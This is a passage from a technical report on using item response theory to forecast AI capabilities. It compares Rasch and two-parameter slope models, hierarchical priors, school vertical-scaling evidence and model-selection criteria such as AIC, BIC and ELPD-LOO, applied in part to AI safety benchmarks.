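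AI benchmarks differ from school tests in other ways too. They usually have far more items and far fewer test-takers, and the abilities of AI models may be skewed or clustered instead of following a bell curve. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined what this does to the estimates. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and simulated tables of results under three common item models, so that they knew the true values. They then compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions:

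- **Marginal maximum likelihood** averages over an assumed distribution of abilities instead of estimating each ability together with the items.
- **Markov chain Monte Carlo** draws a large sample of parameter values that are plausible given the data.
- **Variational inference** replaces that sample with a faster approximation.
- **A pseudo-Siamese neural network**, introduced in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, learns the AI models' abilities and the items' parameters together.

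Classical tools sometimes could not run on large benchmarks. The tools that scaled could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. An analyst with a large benchmark and a few dozen AI models may therefore get a slope for every item from fast software, with no warning that the slopes are unreliable.

Adding items to the benchmark does little to improve the slope estimate for any one item. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) reports simulations in which the uncertainty of item parameters fell with the square root of the number of test-takers, so halving it took four times as many AI models. Public leaderboards can supply large numbers of models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 open-weight AI models to fit the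 items of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. But many leaderboard entries are variants of the same few base models and tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Most are also far too weak to have any hope of passing a hard hazardous task, so adding them provides almost no information about the task's slope.

### Priors and hierarchical slopes

When the data can't determine a slope, an analyst can add an assumption about which slopes are plausible. In a Bayesian fit, this assumption is a prior, a probability distribution for the slope before any results come in. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior, which rules out negative slopes and makes extreme ones unlikely. With this prior, the steepest slopes were more stable when they refitted the item model to a different half of their AI models. Such assumptions need care, as a regularization error in METR's time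 horizons has shown.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* had results from 1,000 AI models per item, enough data to outweigh its prior. But when 998 of the 1,000 fail an item, the estimated slope mostly reflects the prior. The paper used a half-normal prior, which has its highest density at a slope of zero and a median of 0.67. A log-normal prior centred on 1 has a median of 1. If an AI model has a 5% chance of passing an item, a slope of 0.67 puts the item's difficulty 4.4 units above the model's ability, while a slope of 1 puts it 2.9 units above, a difference due entirely to the choice of prior.

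A hierarchical model estimates the prior from the items themselves. It assumes that the logarithms of the slopes follow a normal distribution:

ln a ~ N(μ, τ²).

The data determine both the centre μ and the spread τ. If τ is 0, all items share a slope, which gives the Rasch model. If τ is very large, each item's slope is free, as in an ordinary two-parameter fit. Intermediate values pull each slope towards the average, and the pull is stronger for items with less information. If an item's own results give its log slope with standard error s, then roughly a fraction

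τ²/(τ² + s²)

of its distance from the average survives.

Suppose the average slope is 1, τ is 0.25, and an item's results alone give a slope of 3. If s is 0.1, as it might be for an item with many passes and many failures, the estimate falls only to 2.6. If s is 0.86, about its value in the earlier example with pass rates of 5% and 1.9%, the estimate falls to 1.1. A hierarchical model can therefore behave like the two-parameter model on well-measured items and almost like the Rasch model on hard ones.

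König and colleagues tested the approach in simulations with 50 to 500 test-takers and slope spreads of 0.10, 0.25 (which they regard as typical) and 0.75. With suitable priors on τ, the slope estimates were unbiased on average even with 50 test-takers, and generally more accurate than those from marginal maximum likelihood. With fewer than 100 test-takers, between 11% and 25% of the maximum-likelihood solutions that seemed to have converged contained negative slopes. The hierarchical model underestimated the largest spread, 0.75, which pulls slopes too far towards the average. König and colleagues also fitted the model without trouble to a university exam with 27 items and 80 students, which had previously been scored with the Rasch model because the sample was so small. Wagner, Zitzmann and Hecht (2024) have since published *HBMIRT*, software that fits Rasch and two-parameter models with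 hierarchical priors.

For an item that no AI model has passed, a hierarchical model still returns little more than the distribution of the other items' slopes, but this gives a range that reflects the uncertainty. If the average slope is 1 and τ is 0.25, 95% of slopes lie between 0.6 and 1.6. If τ is 0.6, they lie between 0.3 and 3.2. The difficulty of an item with a 5% pass rate would be between 1.8 and 4.8 units above the AI model's ability with the smaller τ, and between 0.9 and 9.5 units above it with the larger. A forecast that includes this range is less precise than one that uses a single slope, but the single-slope forecast is more precise only because it assumes the slope is known.

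The main weakness of a hierarchical forecast is that it treats a hard task's slope as a draw from the same distribution as the slopes of easier tasks, when it may be steeper. A long intrusion may have many steps that must all succeed, and the five-step example in the previous section had a local slope of 2.4 at a pass rate of 5%, even though each step had a slope of 1. The model used by König and colleagues can partly account for this because it also estimates a correlation between slope and difficulty. If harder items tend to have steeper slopes among those that some AI models pass, it will predict steeper slopes for even harder items. This prediction is an extrapolation, and few of the items that support it will be nearly as hard as the ones in question.

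Information about a task's difficulty can also narrow the estimate of its slope, since the two are tied together along the ridge. Nguyen and Fithian analyze METR's tasks by combining AI models' results on each task with a prior for its difficulty based on how long people take. Their model gives all tasks the same slope, so the prior informs only the difficulties, but in a two-parameter model it would also help estimate each task's slope. Suppose human working time puts a task's difficulty 2.9 units above an AI model's ability, give or take one unit, and the AI model passes it 5% of the time. The slope is then probably between about 0.75 and 1.5. This relies on working time predicting difficulty as well for hazardous tasks as it does for METR's software tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian found the relationship strong but not equally steep at all task lengths.

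### Repeated attempts

Evaluators can also run each AI model on the same item many times. This measures each AI model's pass rate on that item more precisely, and enough attempts can distinguish even a 2.3% pass rate from a 0.7% one. But as Takayama and Shimizu point out, repeated queries to one AI model do not increase the number of test-takers.

The consistent individual strengths described earlier limit how precisely a slope can be estimated from a few AI models. Suppose each AI model's logit on an item departs from the fitted curve by its own fixed amount, and these amounts have a standard deviation of 0.5 across models. A slope estimated from two AI models one unit of ability apart then has a standard error of 0.7, even after infinitely many attempts by both. Only adding AI models, or using AI models further apart in ability, can reduce this error.

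In one experiment, Truong and colleagues had up to 2,500 attempts per question but only 12 AI models. They used the Rasch model for their main analysis of that experiment because the two-parameter model typically needs more test-takers.

### Pass rates and token probabilities as responses

An item model can use a fraction between 0 and 1 for each result, such as the pass rate over many attempts, instead of a pass or failure. On a multiple-choice question, the fraction can be the probability that the AI model assigns to the token (unit of text) for the correct option. Fractions carry more information than a single pass or failure, because AI models with pass rates of 40% and 5% will both usually fail any one attempt.

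Truong and colleagues do this with a method called Beta-IRT. They keep the Rasch or two-parameter formula for the expected response but let the observed fraction vary around it according to a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. In simulations with 100 questions and 2 to 128 test-takers, Beta-IRT recovered the Rasch difficulties almost perfectly with only two test-takers, while fitting the model to passes and failures required at least 64 for similar accuracy. For the two-parameter model, Beta-IRT's error stayed below 0.7 at every sample size, and the error from fitting passes and failures came close to Beta-IRT's only with 128 test-takers.

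An error of 0.7 is not small when the standard deviation is about 0.6 for the true slopes and 1 for the difficulties. The simulated conditions were also favorable. Two test-takers could be enough because the simulated fractions lay very close to the true curve, with one percentage point of noise and no individual strengths. That much noise is negligible near a pass rate of 50%, but on a hard task it is more than half the gap between 2.3% and 0.7%.

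Takayama and Shimizu's method combines fractions and pass–fail results in one two-parameter fit. A fraction q counts in the likelihood as q of a pass and 1 − q of a failure. The method assumes only that both kinds of response have the same expected value, not that the fractions follow a particular distribution. In their simulations, adding 50 AI models with probability responses to 100 with pass–fail results improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 more with pass–fail results. But adding a few AI models with pass–fail results to a sample of probability responses at first made the item estimates worse, because the fit gave the noisier pass–fail results equal weight.

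The assumption that token probabilities and pass–fail results have equal expected values is doubtful. If an AI model always assigns 60% to the correct option and always picks the most probable one, its average token probability is 0.6 but its pass rate is 100%. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 AI models that had both kinds of MMLU results and found that the pass–fail results tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the gap in average scores disappeared when they converted the probabilities into answers by taking the most probable option. A slope fitted to token probabilities may therefore differ from the slope of the pass rate, and a crossing date depends on the latter.

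Their MMLU data also show that even thousands of AI models may reveal little about hard items. The data cover more than 6,500 entries, nearly all with token probabilities. The fitted slope was zero for 121 of 270 questions on high school mathematics, compared with 5 of 193 on high school government and politics. Guessing probably explains much of the difference, since AI models that don't know the answer score about 25%, whatever their ability. AI models have since learned to answer most questions of this kind, so a forecaster who had treated the zero slopes as properties of the questions would have wrongly predicted no progress.

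Token probabilities are seldom available for hard, hazardous tasks. No single token represents success in a network intrusion, and Takayama and Shimizu note that AI models that reason before answering have no direct next-token probability for the final answer. The remaining fractional measure is the pass rate over repeated attempts, which requires a full run of the task for each attempt and is usually zero when the task is hard enough.

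## What equal slopes do to the ability scale

The slopes of easier tasks also matter to a forecast, because they affect the ability estimates whose trend the forecaster extends. The Rasch and two-parameter models both estimate an AI model's ability from the items it passes, but they weight those items differently.

### Counting passes and weighting them

Write x = 1 for a pass and x = 0 for a failure. Under the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the probability of an AI model's results is

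θ·Σax − Σabx − Σ ln(1 + e^(a(θ − b))),

where each sum runs over the items that the AI model attempted. The second term does not involve ability, and the third does not involve the results. The results can therefore affect the ability estimate only through Σax, which is the sum of the slopes of the items passed. Statisticians call such a quantity a sufficient statistic, because it contains everything in the data that bears on the estimate. Under the Rasch model every slope is 1, so the sufficient statistic is simply the number of passes.

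Suppose a test has four items of difficulty 0, with slopes of 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2. One AI model passes only the two items with slope 0.5, and another passes only the two with slope 2. The Rasch model gives both an ability of 0 because each passed two items. The two-parameter model weights each pass by the item's slope, so they score 1 and 4 out of a possible 5, which gives abilities of −0.86 and 0.86.

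The weights reflect how much evidence each pass provides. The odds that an AI model has ability θ + 1 rather than θ are e^a times as high if it passes an item as if it fails. This factor is 1.6 for the shallow items and 7.4 for the steep ones. Difficulty does not affect the weights in either item model, so if two items have the same slope, an AI model that passes only the harder one gets the same ability estimate as one that passes only the easier one.

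When all AI models attempt the same items, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their percentage scores. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that evaluators who report average scores as a measure of ability implicitly assume the Rasch model, and should check that it fits before trusting the averages.

The weighted score is reliable only if the slope estimates are accurate. If all four true slopes were 1 and the estimates differed by chance, the tie would be correct and the gap of 1.7 units would be noise. With 40 test-takers, Özdemir's typical slope error of 1.29 could produce differences of this size.

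### Steady growth that looks like acceleration

Chance differences in slope tend to average out over a long benchmark, but a systematic relationship between slope and difficulty remains and can change the shape of the ability trend.

Take a benchmark with equal numbers of easy items (difficulty −2, slope 0.5) and hard items (difficulty 2, slope 2). The true ability of the best AI model rises from 0 to 3, one unit a year. A forecaster who assumes equal slopes converts the average pass rate into an ability on a Rasch scale with the same difficulties, −2 and 2:

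| True ability | Pass rate, easy items | Pass rate, hard items | Average | Ability on the Rasch scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 2% | 37% | −1.1 |
| 1 | 82% | 12% | 47% | −0.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 92% | 88% | 90% | 3.4 |

On the Rasch scale, ability rises by 0.8 in the first year, 1.9 in the second and 1.8 in the third, so steady progress looks like a sudden acceleration. In the first year, most of the AI model's passes are on shallow items, whose pass rates rise only slightly as ability grows, so the Rasch model estimates slow growth. Ability then reaches the range where pass rates on the steep items rise quickly, and the estimated growth speeds up.

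A forecaster who saw only the first year and extrapolated its gain of 0.8 would expect the hard items to take another 2.8 years to reach a 50% pass rate, but they take one. The error shrinks once the frontier reaches the hard items, because ability measured on the stretched scale then rises by nearly two logits a year, which is the true rate for those items.

The same pattern appears if the forecaster estimates the difficulties instead of using the true ones. With many items of each kind and one AI model at each of the four abilities, the difficulties in a Rasch fit are about −1.45 and 1.45, and the yearly gains are 0.6, 1.4 and 1.7.

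If the easy items were steep and the hard ones shallow, the distortion would be reversed. A Rasch model would estimate true abilities of −3, −2, −1 and 0 as −3.4, −1.6, 0.3 and 1.1, making steady progress look like a slowdown. A two-parameter model with the correct slopes would show steady growth in both cases. If progress on a Rasch scale appears to change pace just as AI models move from one kind of task to another, that is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

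### Growth scales in schools

School testing agencies have a similar problem when they measure how much children learn from year to year. A third-grade test is too easy for sixth-graders, so the agencies give some of the same items in neighbouring grades and use them to link the tests into one scale, called a vertical scale.

In *Vertical Scaling in Value-Added Models for Student Learning*, Briggs, Weeks and Wiley (2008) built eight vertical scales from the same reading tests in Colorado, with about 56,000 students in each grade and year. They varied the item model and the methods of linking the tests and estimating each student's ability. Four scales used the equal-slope model, and the other four used the three-parameter model, which gives each item its own slope and a floor for guessing.

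Between grades 3 and 5, average growth was 0.29 logits a year on the equal-slope scale and 0.45 on the three-parameter scale, or 54% more, when the other two choices were the same. With a different linking method, the figures were 0.29 and 0.38. Part of the gap is just a difference in units, since the three-parameter scales also spread students further apart within each grade. Dividing the gains by the spread of scores removes any uniform stretching:

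| Grades compared | Gain in standard deviations, equal slopes | Gain in standard deviations, three-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.439 | 0.508 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.372 | 0.420 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.245 | 0.213 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.092 | 0.076 |

Growth slows on both scales, but more on the three-parameter scale. From the first comparison to the third, the gain falls by 44% with equal slopes and by 58% with the three-parameter model. So the item model changed the shape of the trend as well as its units. These figures can't separate the effect of the slopes from the effect of the guessing floor.

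With equal slopes, the correlation between students' starting level and growth was −0.84, which suggests that weaker readers were catching up rapidly. With the three-parameter model, the correlation was −0.21. The choice of model could similarly affect whether trailing AI developers appear to be closing the gap.

Comparisons between schools were more robust. Briggs and colleagues estimated how much each school added to its students' progress, and these estimates correlated at 0.79 or higher across the eight scales. Absolute judgements varied more. In grade 4, 271 schools were rated above average on one scale and 207 on another that differed from it in all three choices.

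*The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (Briggs and Weeks, 2009) reports that growth slowed with age on all eight scales. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) found a similar slowdown across 16 US states. Some of this slowdown may come from the item models. *IRT Model Misspecification and Measurement of Growth in Vertical Scaling* (Bolt, Deng and Lee, 2014) simulated students answering items that followed Samejima's asymmetric curves, like the five-step task described earlier. Vertical scales built from these simulated results with two- and three-parameter models showed an artificial slowdown in growth across grades.

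The five-step task suggests how this could happen. Its local slope is about 1.3 at a pass rate of 50% and 1.1 at 80%. If fourth-graders pass a linking item half the time and fifth-graders pass it 80% of the time, a two-parameter fit will give a shallower slope in the fifth grade. Linking rests on the assumption that the item has not changed, so the difference in slope is treated as a difference in units, and the fifth-grade scale shrinks by roughly 15%. The next link shrinks the sixth-grade scale again, and the reductions accumulate.

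AI benchmarks form similar chains, as harder ones replace those that models have saturated. If many of their tasks have several steps that must all succeed, a two-parameter scale could make steady progress look slower than it is. The misfit may be hard to notice. It seemed negligible for individual items in the school simulations, and Bolt and Liao (2022) warn in *Item Complexity* that analysts easily miss asymmetric curves because the ability scale can stretch or compress to fit them.

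### The case for equal slopes

Defenders of the Rasch model argue that items need equal slopes for the results to count as measurements, though they do not usually claim that real items have them. In *Some Insights into Objective Measurement*, the psychometrician David Andrich (1998) calls this argument the most telling lesson of working with Georg Rasch. The model specifies what measurement requires, so its justification does not depend on how well it fits any particular data.

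The central requirement is specific objectivity, a term that Rasch, in *On Specific Objectivity*, dates to the early 1960s. It means that a comparison between two people should not depend on which items they attempted, and a comparison between two items should not depend on who attempted them. Under the Rasch model, the odds that AI model 1 passes an item, divided by the odds that AI model 2 passes it, are

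e^(θ₁ − θ₂),

whatever the item's difficulty. Under the two-parameter model the ratio is e^(a(θ₁ − θ₂)), so it depends on the slope of the item.

The same property lets evaluators compare items without knowing the AI models' abilities. Under the Rasch model, among AI models that pass exactly one of two items, the expected share that passed the first is σ(b₂ − b₁), whatever their ability. An evaluator could therefore estimate the difference in difficulty from old AI models and apply it to new ones. Under the two-parameter model, the share changes with ability, so estimates from old and new AI models would differ unless the evaluator also knew the slopes.

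Equal slopes are closely related to the sufficiency of the raw score, which means that the number of passes contains all the information the responses give about ability. Wright points out in *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* that the Rasch model is the only item model for pass–fail responses consistent with scoring a test by the number of right answers. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a proof that assumes the pass rate is an increasing function of θ − b and the number of passes is a sufficient statistic. Under these assumptions, the logit of the pass rate must be linear in ability, with the same slope for every item. Choosing units that make this slope 1 gives the Rasch model.

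Benjamin Wright, the best-known advocate of the Rasch model in the United States, made a broader argument in a public debate with Ronald Hambleton. Wright (1992) said in *IRT in the 1990s* that one more unit of a measurement is always the same amount, like an inch on a carpenter's ruler. He gave the example of a reading scale on which "red" is easier than "octopus", which is easier than "equestrian". If the items' curves cross, the order of the words changes with the child's ability, and the scale no longer has a single meaning. Wright argued that an analyst who finds such items should look for better data instead of a more flexible item model.

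Items that don't fit the Rasch model are sometimes faulty. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) searched nine AI benchmarks for items whose results conflicted with the model's assumptions, such as items that stronger AI models passed less often. On the benchmark where the search worked best, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. The faults included wrong answer keys and a grader that treated "$7.00" and "7" as different answers. Removing such questions improves any ability scale.

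Wright also objected that slopes are impossible to estimate. An item that correlates strongly with the total score gets a large weight. That weight raises the item's correlation with the new weighted total, which raises its weight again, until the item dominates the scale. This was a serious problem with the software of the time, but the priors and hierarchical methods described in the previous section prevent it.

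### The case for fitting the data

In *Hambleton's 9 Theses*, a summary of the same debate, Hambleton argues that scientists develop models to fit data, not the reverse. He says decades of test construction had shown that items always differ in slope, and that Frederic Lord rejected an equal-slope model in the 1950s because it fitted his data poorly. Dropping items that don't fit the Rasch model changes the nature of the test and may discard some of the best items. He considers sufficient statistics convenient but not essential, since a raw score is sufficient only if the Rasch model fits.

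Advocates of the Rasch model replied that it doesn't require anyone to drop items. Test developers use it to find odd items, then decide what to do with them. An unusually steep item may also be a poor one if it mostly repeats what other items test. That can happen in AI benchmarks, where near-duplicate questions may look steep because AI models tend to pass or fail them together.

The statistician Harvey Goldstein objected to requiring that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. He called this "extremely restrictive" and saw no theoretical reason for it. Linacre and Fisher reply in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement* that without a fixed order, one could not say that division is harder than addition, only that it is harder for people at some level of ability. They regard selecting suitable data as normal scientific practice.

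*Controversy and the Rasch model* (Andrich, 2004) explains the dispute as a clash between two legitimate but incompatible paradigms, in Thomas Kuhn's sense. That may be why it has lasted so long. A forecaster has a narrower purpose than either side. School examiners can often replace a question that fits the model poorly with another on the same topic, but a forecaster who wants to know when AI models will be able to break into a defended network can't replace that task with one whose slope is more convenient.

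Dropping misfitting items can also leave a test that captures too little of the progress. In the earlier example, a forecaster could remove all the hard items. The remaining easy items would share a slope, fit the Rasch model perfectly and show steady growth. But their pass rate would rise only from 73% to 92% over the three years, while the pass rate on the tasks of interest rose from 2% to 88%.

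These considerations favour using items with similar slopes to set the ability scale, which keeps most of the benefits of specific objectivity, and then allowing each hazardous task its own slope on that scale. This requires enough items with similar slopes near the frontier, and the slopes of the hazardous tasks remain as hard to estimate as before.

Specific objectivity is a property of data that fit the Rasch model, as *Specific objectivity* notes, and fitting the model to other data does not create it. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* gives an example from a US mathematics test for grades 3 to 7. On a Rasch scale, growth between grades looked much larger when the tests were linked with items from the upper grade than with items from the lower grade. If the data had fitted the Rasch model, the choice of linking items would have made no difference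 beyond chance.

### Why neither model guarantees equal units

Laying two rods end to end shows that their lengths add up, which is why a centimetre means the same thing everywhere on a ruler. No comparable operation exists for ability. Michell, in a reply to Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), argues that psychologists can and should test whether a psychological attribute is a quantity, and criticises them for assuming that it is.

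The theory of conjoint measurement provides such a test. It asks whether each AI model and each item can have a number such that the sum of the two numbers puts all the pass rates in the right order. If so, ability and difficulty have a common unit. The following pass rates come from a two-parameter model with item slopes of 1, 0.5 and 2:

| AI model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
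| Weak (θ = 0) | 27% | 55% | 38% |
| Middling (θ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 82% |
| Strong (θ = 2) | 73% | 77% | 97% |

The weak AI model passes item 2 more often (55%) than the middling one passes item 1 (50%). If pass rates rise with the sum of a number for the model and a number for the item, switching from item 1 to item 2 must add more than moving from the weak model to the middling one. The middling model passes item 3 more often (82%) than the strong one passes item 2 (77%), so switching from item 2 to item 3 must add more than moving from the middling model to the strong one. The weak model should then pass item 3 more often than the strong one passes item 1. But the weak model passes item 3 only 38% of the time, while the strong one passes item 1 73% of the time, so no set of numbers can produce this order by addition.

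Psychometricians call the condition that fails here double cancellation. Results that follow the Rasch model always satisfy it, but results that follow a two-parameter model with unequal slopes can violate it. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that the two-parameter model has equal units only by stipulation, because the rate at which log-odds rise with ability depends on the item.

School psychologists can seldom run this test because students remember repeated questions, but AI evaluators can because an AI model can start each attempt afresh. Stanford AIMS Lab cautions that curves other than the logistic can also pass, and that an analyst can nearly always get a pass by deleting enough items. It adds that even a genuine pass does not show that the items measure the intended skill, because they might measure how much of the benchmark each AI model has memorised.

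A scale that passes the test has equal units only in a limited sense. Even if the Rasch model fits perfectly, ability can also be measured as φ = e^θ. The pass rate is then φ/(φ + e^b), and every prediction about the present data stays the same, but forecasts can differ. If ability is 0, 1 and 2 on the θ scale in successive years, it is 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the φ scale. A straight line through the last two points gives 3 for the next year on the θ scale and 12.1 on the φ scale, which corresponds to a θ of only 2.5. For an item of difficulty 3, the forecast pass rate is 50% using θ and 38% using φ.

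Past test results can't determine which straight line will continue. The logit scale is convenient because equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success by the same factor, but AI progress need not be steady in those units. A forecaster needs a separate reason to expect a straight line, such as a long record of steady growth on that scale.

The meaning of a unit can also change from one end of a scale to the other. *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement* (Liao, Bolt and Kim, 2024) analyzes a reading test taken by more than 75,000 young children. Children named letters in the easiest items, and decoded words and filled in blanks in the hardest. The results suggested two distinct skills, with a correlation of about 0.6. When hard items draw on a different skill from easy ones, a two-parameter model still places everyone on a single scale,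 but a unit mostly represents the easy items' skill near the bottom and the hard items' skill near the top.

Cyber benchmarks may have the same structure, with short questions about known vulnerabilities at the easy end and long autonomous intrusions at the hard end. The past trend in ability would then mostly reflect progress in technical knowledge, while the forecast would depend on progress in planning and recovering from errors. With either item model, results on the easy items alone cannot show whether these skills will improve at the same pace as technical knowledge.

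## Criteria for choosing between the two models

The two-parameter model always fits a table of results at least as well as the Rasch model, because the Rasch model is the special case in which all slopes are equal. A better fit therefore does not show that items really differ in slope. To test that, statisticians either penalize the two-parameter model for its extra slopes or compare both models on results left out of the fitting.

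### Likelihood-ratio test, AIC and BIC

The log-likelihood of a fit, written ℓ, is the logarithm of the probability that the fit gives to the observed table. Three common criteria start from the likelihood-ratio statistic

LR = 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁),

where ℓ₁ belongs to the Rasch model and ℓ₂ to the two-parameter model. The two-parameter model has k extra parameters, about one per item.

The likelihood-ratio test checks whether LR is larger than chance would produce. Even if all items share a slope, separate slopes will fit some of the noise, and each adds about 1 to LR on average. For 520 items, LR would then average about 520 and exceed 574 only 5% of the time, so an analyst rejects equal slopes when LR is above 574. With enough data, the test rejects equal slopes even when the differences are too small to matter. *A stochastic approximation expectation maximization algorithm* notes that such tests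 tend to select large models and are valid only if the larger model fits the data.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is −2ℓ plus 2 for every parameter, and lower values are better. It estimates how well each fitted item model would predict new data from the same source. AIC favours the two-parameter model if LR exceeds 2k. Suppose the true slopes have variance τ² around their average and the estimated slopes have error variance s². Each extra slope adds about 1 + τ²/s² to LR, which exceeds 2 when τ² is larger than s². So AIC favours separate slopes roughly when the estimates are closer to the true slopes than the average slope is.

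The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with ln n, where n is the sample size, so it favours the two-parameter model only if LR exceeds k·ln n. It approximates a comparison of the two models' probabilities given the data. *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Methods for Factorial Invariance with Latent Distribution Heterogeneity* describes the BIC's penalty as the most severe of the usual information criteria.

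The value of BIC depends on what the analyst counts as the sample. If 172 AI models each attempt 520 items, there are 172 test-takers but 89,440 responses. Psychometricians usually count test-takers. *A New Extension of the Binomial Error Model for Responses to Items* does so, and still calls BIC overly conservative. For a table of this size, each criterion favours separate slopes when the gain per slope, LR/k, is above the following level:

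| Criterion | Required gain per slope |
|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level | 1.1 |
| AIC | 2 |
| BIC, counting AI models | 5.1 |
| BIC, counting single responses | 11.4 |

### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made this comparison on each of their eight safety benchmarks, each time using the AI models with complete results, roughly 170 of 192. The benchmarks test refusals and truthfulness, so the comparison is not direct evidence about hazardous capabilities, but it clearly shows how the criteria can disagree.

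On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the two-parameter model's AIC is better by 1,005, but the Rasch model's BIC is better by 632. The AIC penalty for 520 extra slopes is 1,040, so LR must be about 1,005 + 1,040 = 2,045. The BIC penalty must be about 2,045 + 632 = 2,677, or 5.1 per slope, which is the logarithm of 172. The same arithmetic gives the gain per slope on the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Gain per slope | AIC favours | BIC favours |
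|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 3.9 | two-parameter by 1,005 | Rasch by 632 |
| HarmBench | 296 | 4.1 | two-parameter by 615 | Rasch by 304 |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | 4.5 | two-parameter by 1,088 | Rasch by 280 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | 3.1 | two-parameter by 903 | Rasch by 1,560 |
| AHB | 676 | 2.9 | two-parameter by 578 | Rasch by 1,539 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | 2.6 | two-parameter by 787 | Rasch by 3,319 |
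| Health-ORSC | 200 | 5.7 | two-parameter by 748 | two-parameter by 125 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 2.6 | two-parameter by 460 | Rasch by 2,089 |

The likelihood-ratio test rejects equal slopes on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. If the sample size in BIC were the number of individual responses instead of the number of AI models, BIC would favour the Rasch model on all eight, because the required gain on Health-ORSC would rise from 5.1 to about 10.4.

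Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that the BIC result comes from a large penalty applied to each of hundreds of slopes and is not substantive support for equal slopes. Their main evidence is that the fitted slopes on each benchmark vary by roughly a factor of ten.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because fitted slopes vary partly by chance. A split-half check divided the AI models at random into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and selected the 25 items with the steepest slopes in the first half. In the second half, those items' slopes were only 28% as large on AdvBench and 38% as large on HarmBench. With priors on the slopes, the figures were 68% and 76%.

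Even the higher figures don't show that slopes differ. If every true slope were 1 and chance made the steepest 25 items look like 1.5, their estimated slopes would fall to about 1 in the second half, which is still 67% of the original estimate. A better test would be whether the same items were still steeper than average in the second half.

The gain per slope supports the same conclusion better. On AdvBench it is 3.9, whereas chance alone would give about 1. By the formula above, the true variance of the slopes is about 2.9 times the error variance, so a hierarchical fit would keep about three quarters of a typical item's distance from the average slope. On TruthfulQA, where the gain is smallest, it would keep about 60%. These rough estimates treat all slopes as equally well measured, but they suggest that items really do differ in slope on every benchmark.

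BIC favours the Rasch model despite these differences because its penalty corresponds to a very wide prior for each slope, with only as much information as a single AI model's result. With 172 AI models, the standard deviation of this prior is about 13 times the standard error of a slope. If the standard error of the log slope is 0.2, a slope 14 times the average is only about one standard deviation from the centre of the prior. When the prior is instead as wide as the estimated spread of the true slopes, the Bayesian comparison on AdvBench favours the two-parameter model by about 810, on the same scale where BIC favoured the Rasch model by 632.

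All these calculations assume that the AI models are independent test-takers. If every AI model appeared twice in the data, LR would double without any new information. Chance would then add 2 per slope, and the AIC threshold should be 4 instead of 2, which AdvBench would just miss. Developers release many close variants of the same AI model, so the evidence for unequal slopes is weaker than the formulas imply, though how much weaker is hard to say.

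The choice of sample size for BIC matters less when data are plentiful. The published values in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) imply a BIC sample of about 1.9 million responses and roughly 315 extra slopes. The gain in fit per slope is about 96, far above the penalty of 14.5, so the two-parameter model has the better BIC by a wide margin. Yet the ability estimates from the two fits correlate at 0.977, so a large improvement in fit can leave the order of the AI models almost unchanged.

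A statistically decisive gain can also be small per response. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* divides AIC by twice the number of responses and treats a difference above 0.001 in the result as notable. The difference on AdvBench is 0.0056, well above that threshold, but it means the two-parameter model gives a typical response a probability only about 0.6% higher, after the correction for its extra slopes.

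### Cross-validation and ELPD-LOO

In cross-validation, an analyst removes part of the data, fits both item models to the rest, and compares their predictions for the removed part. The usual score is log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the actual result, and the model with the lower total is better. If the predicted pass rate is 20%, a pass adds 1.61 to the total and a failure adds 0.22. The score needs no penalty for extra parameters, because slopes fitted to noise predict the removed results badly.

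Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one observation at a time. Its Bayesian version, ELPD-LOO, stands for the expected log predictive density estimated by leave-one-out:

ELPD-LOO = Σ ln p(xᵢ | all observations except xᵢ).

Each prediction is an average over the parameter values that are plausible given the other observations. Higher ELPD-LOO values are better, and analysts report the difference between two item models with a standard error. For example, if the two-parameter model's log probabilities are higher by 0.005 on average over 10,000 responses, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ELPD-LOO difference is 10,000 × 0.005 = 50, with a standard error of √10,000 × 0.1 = 10.

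Refitting an item model 10,000 times would be slow, so software usually reweights the results of a single fit. This shortcut is unreliable when one response strongly influences a parameter, as the only pass on a hard item does. For hard, hazardous tasks, an analyst should therefore refit the item model without those responses.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), a study from outside AI testing, used the Rasch model for its main analysis, with words as the items and children as the test-takers. The two-parameter model had a substantially better ELPD-LOO in every language. The paper then estimated how fast learning accelerates under both models. Forecasters could likewise estimate crossing dates under both, because a difference in ELPD-LOO does not show how much those dates would change.

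### Results from capability benchmarks

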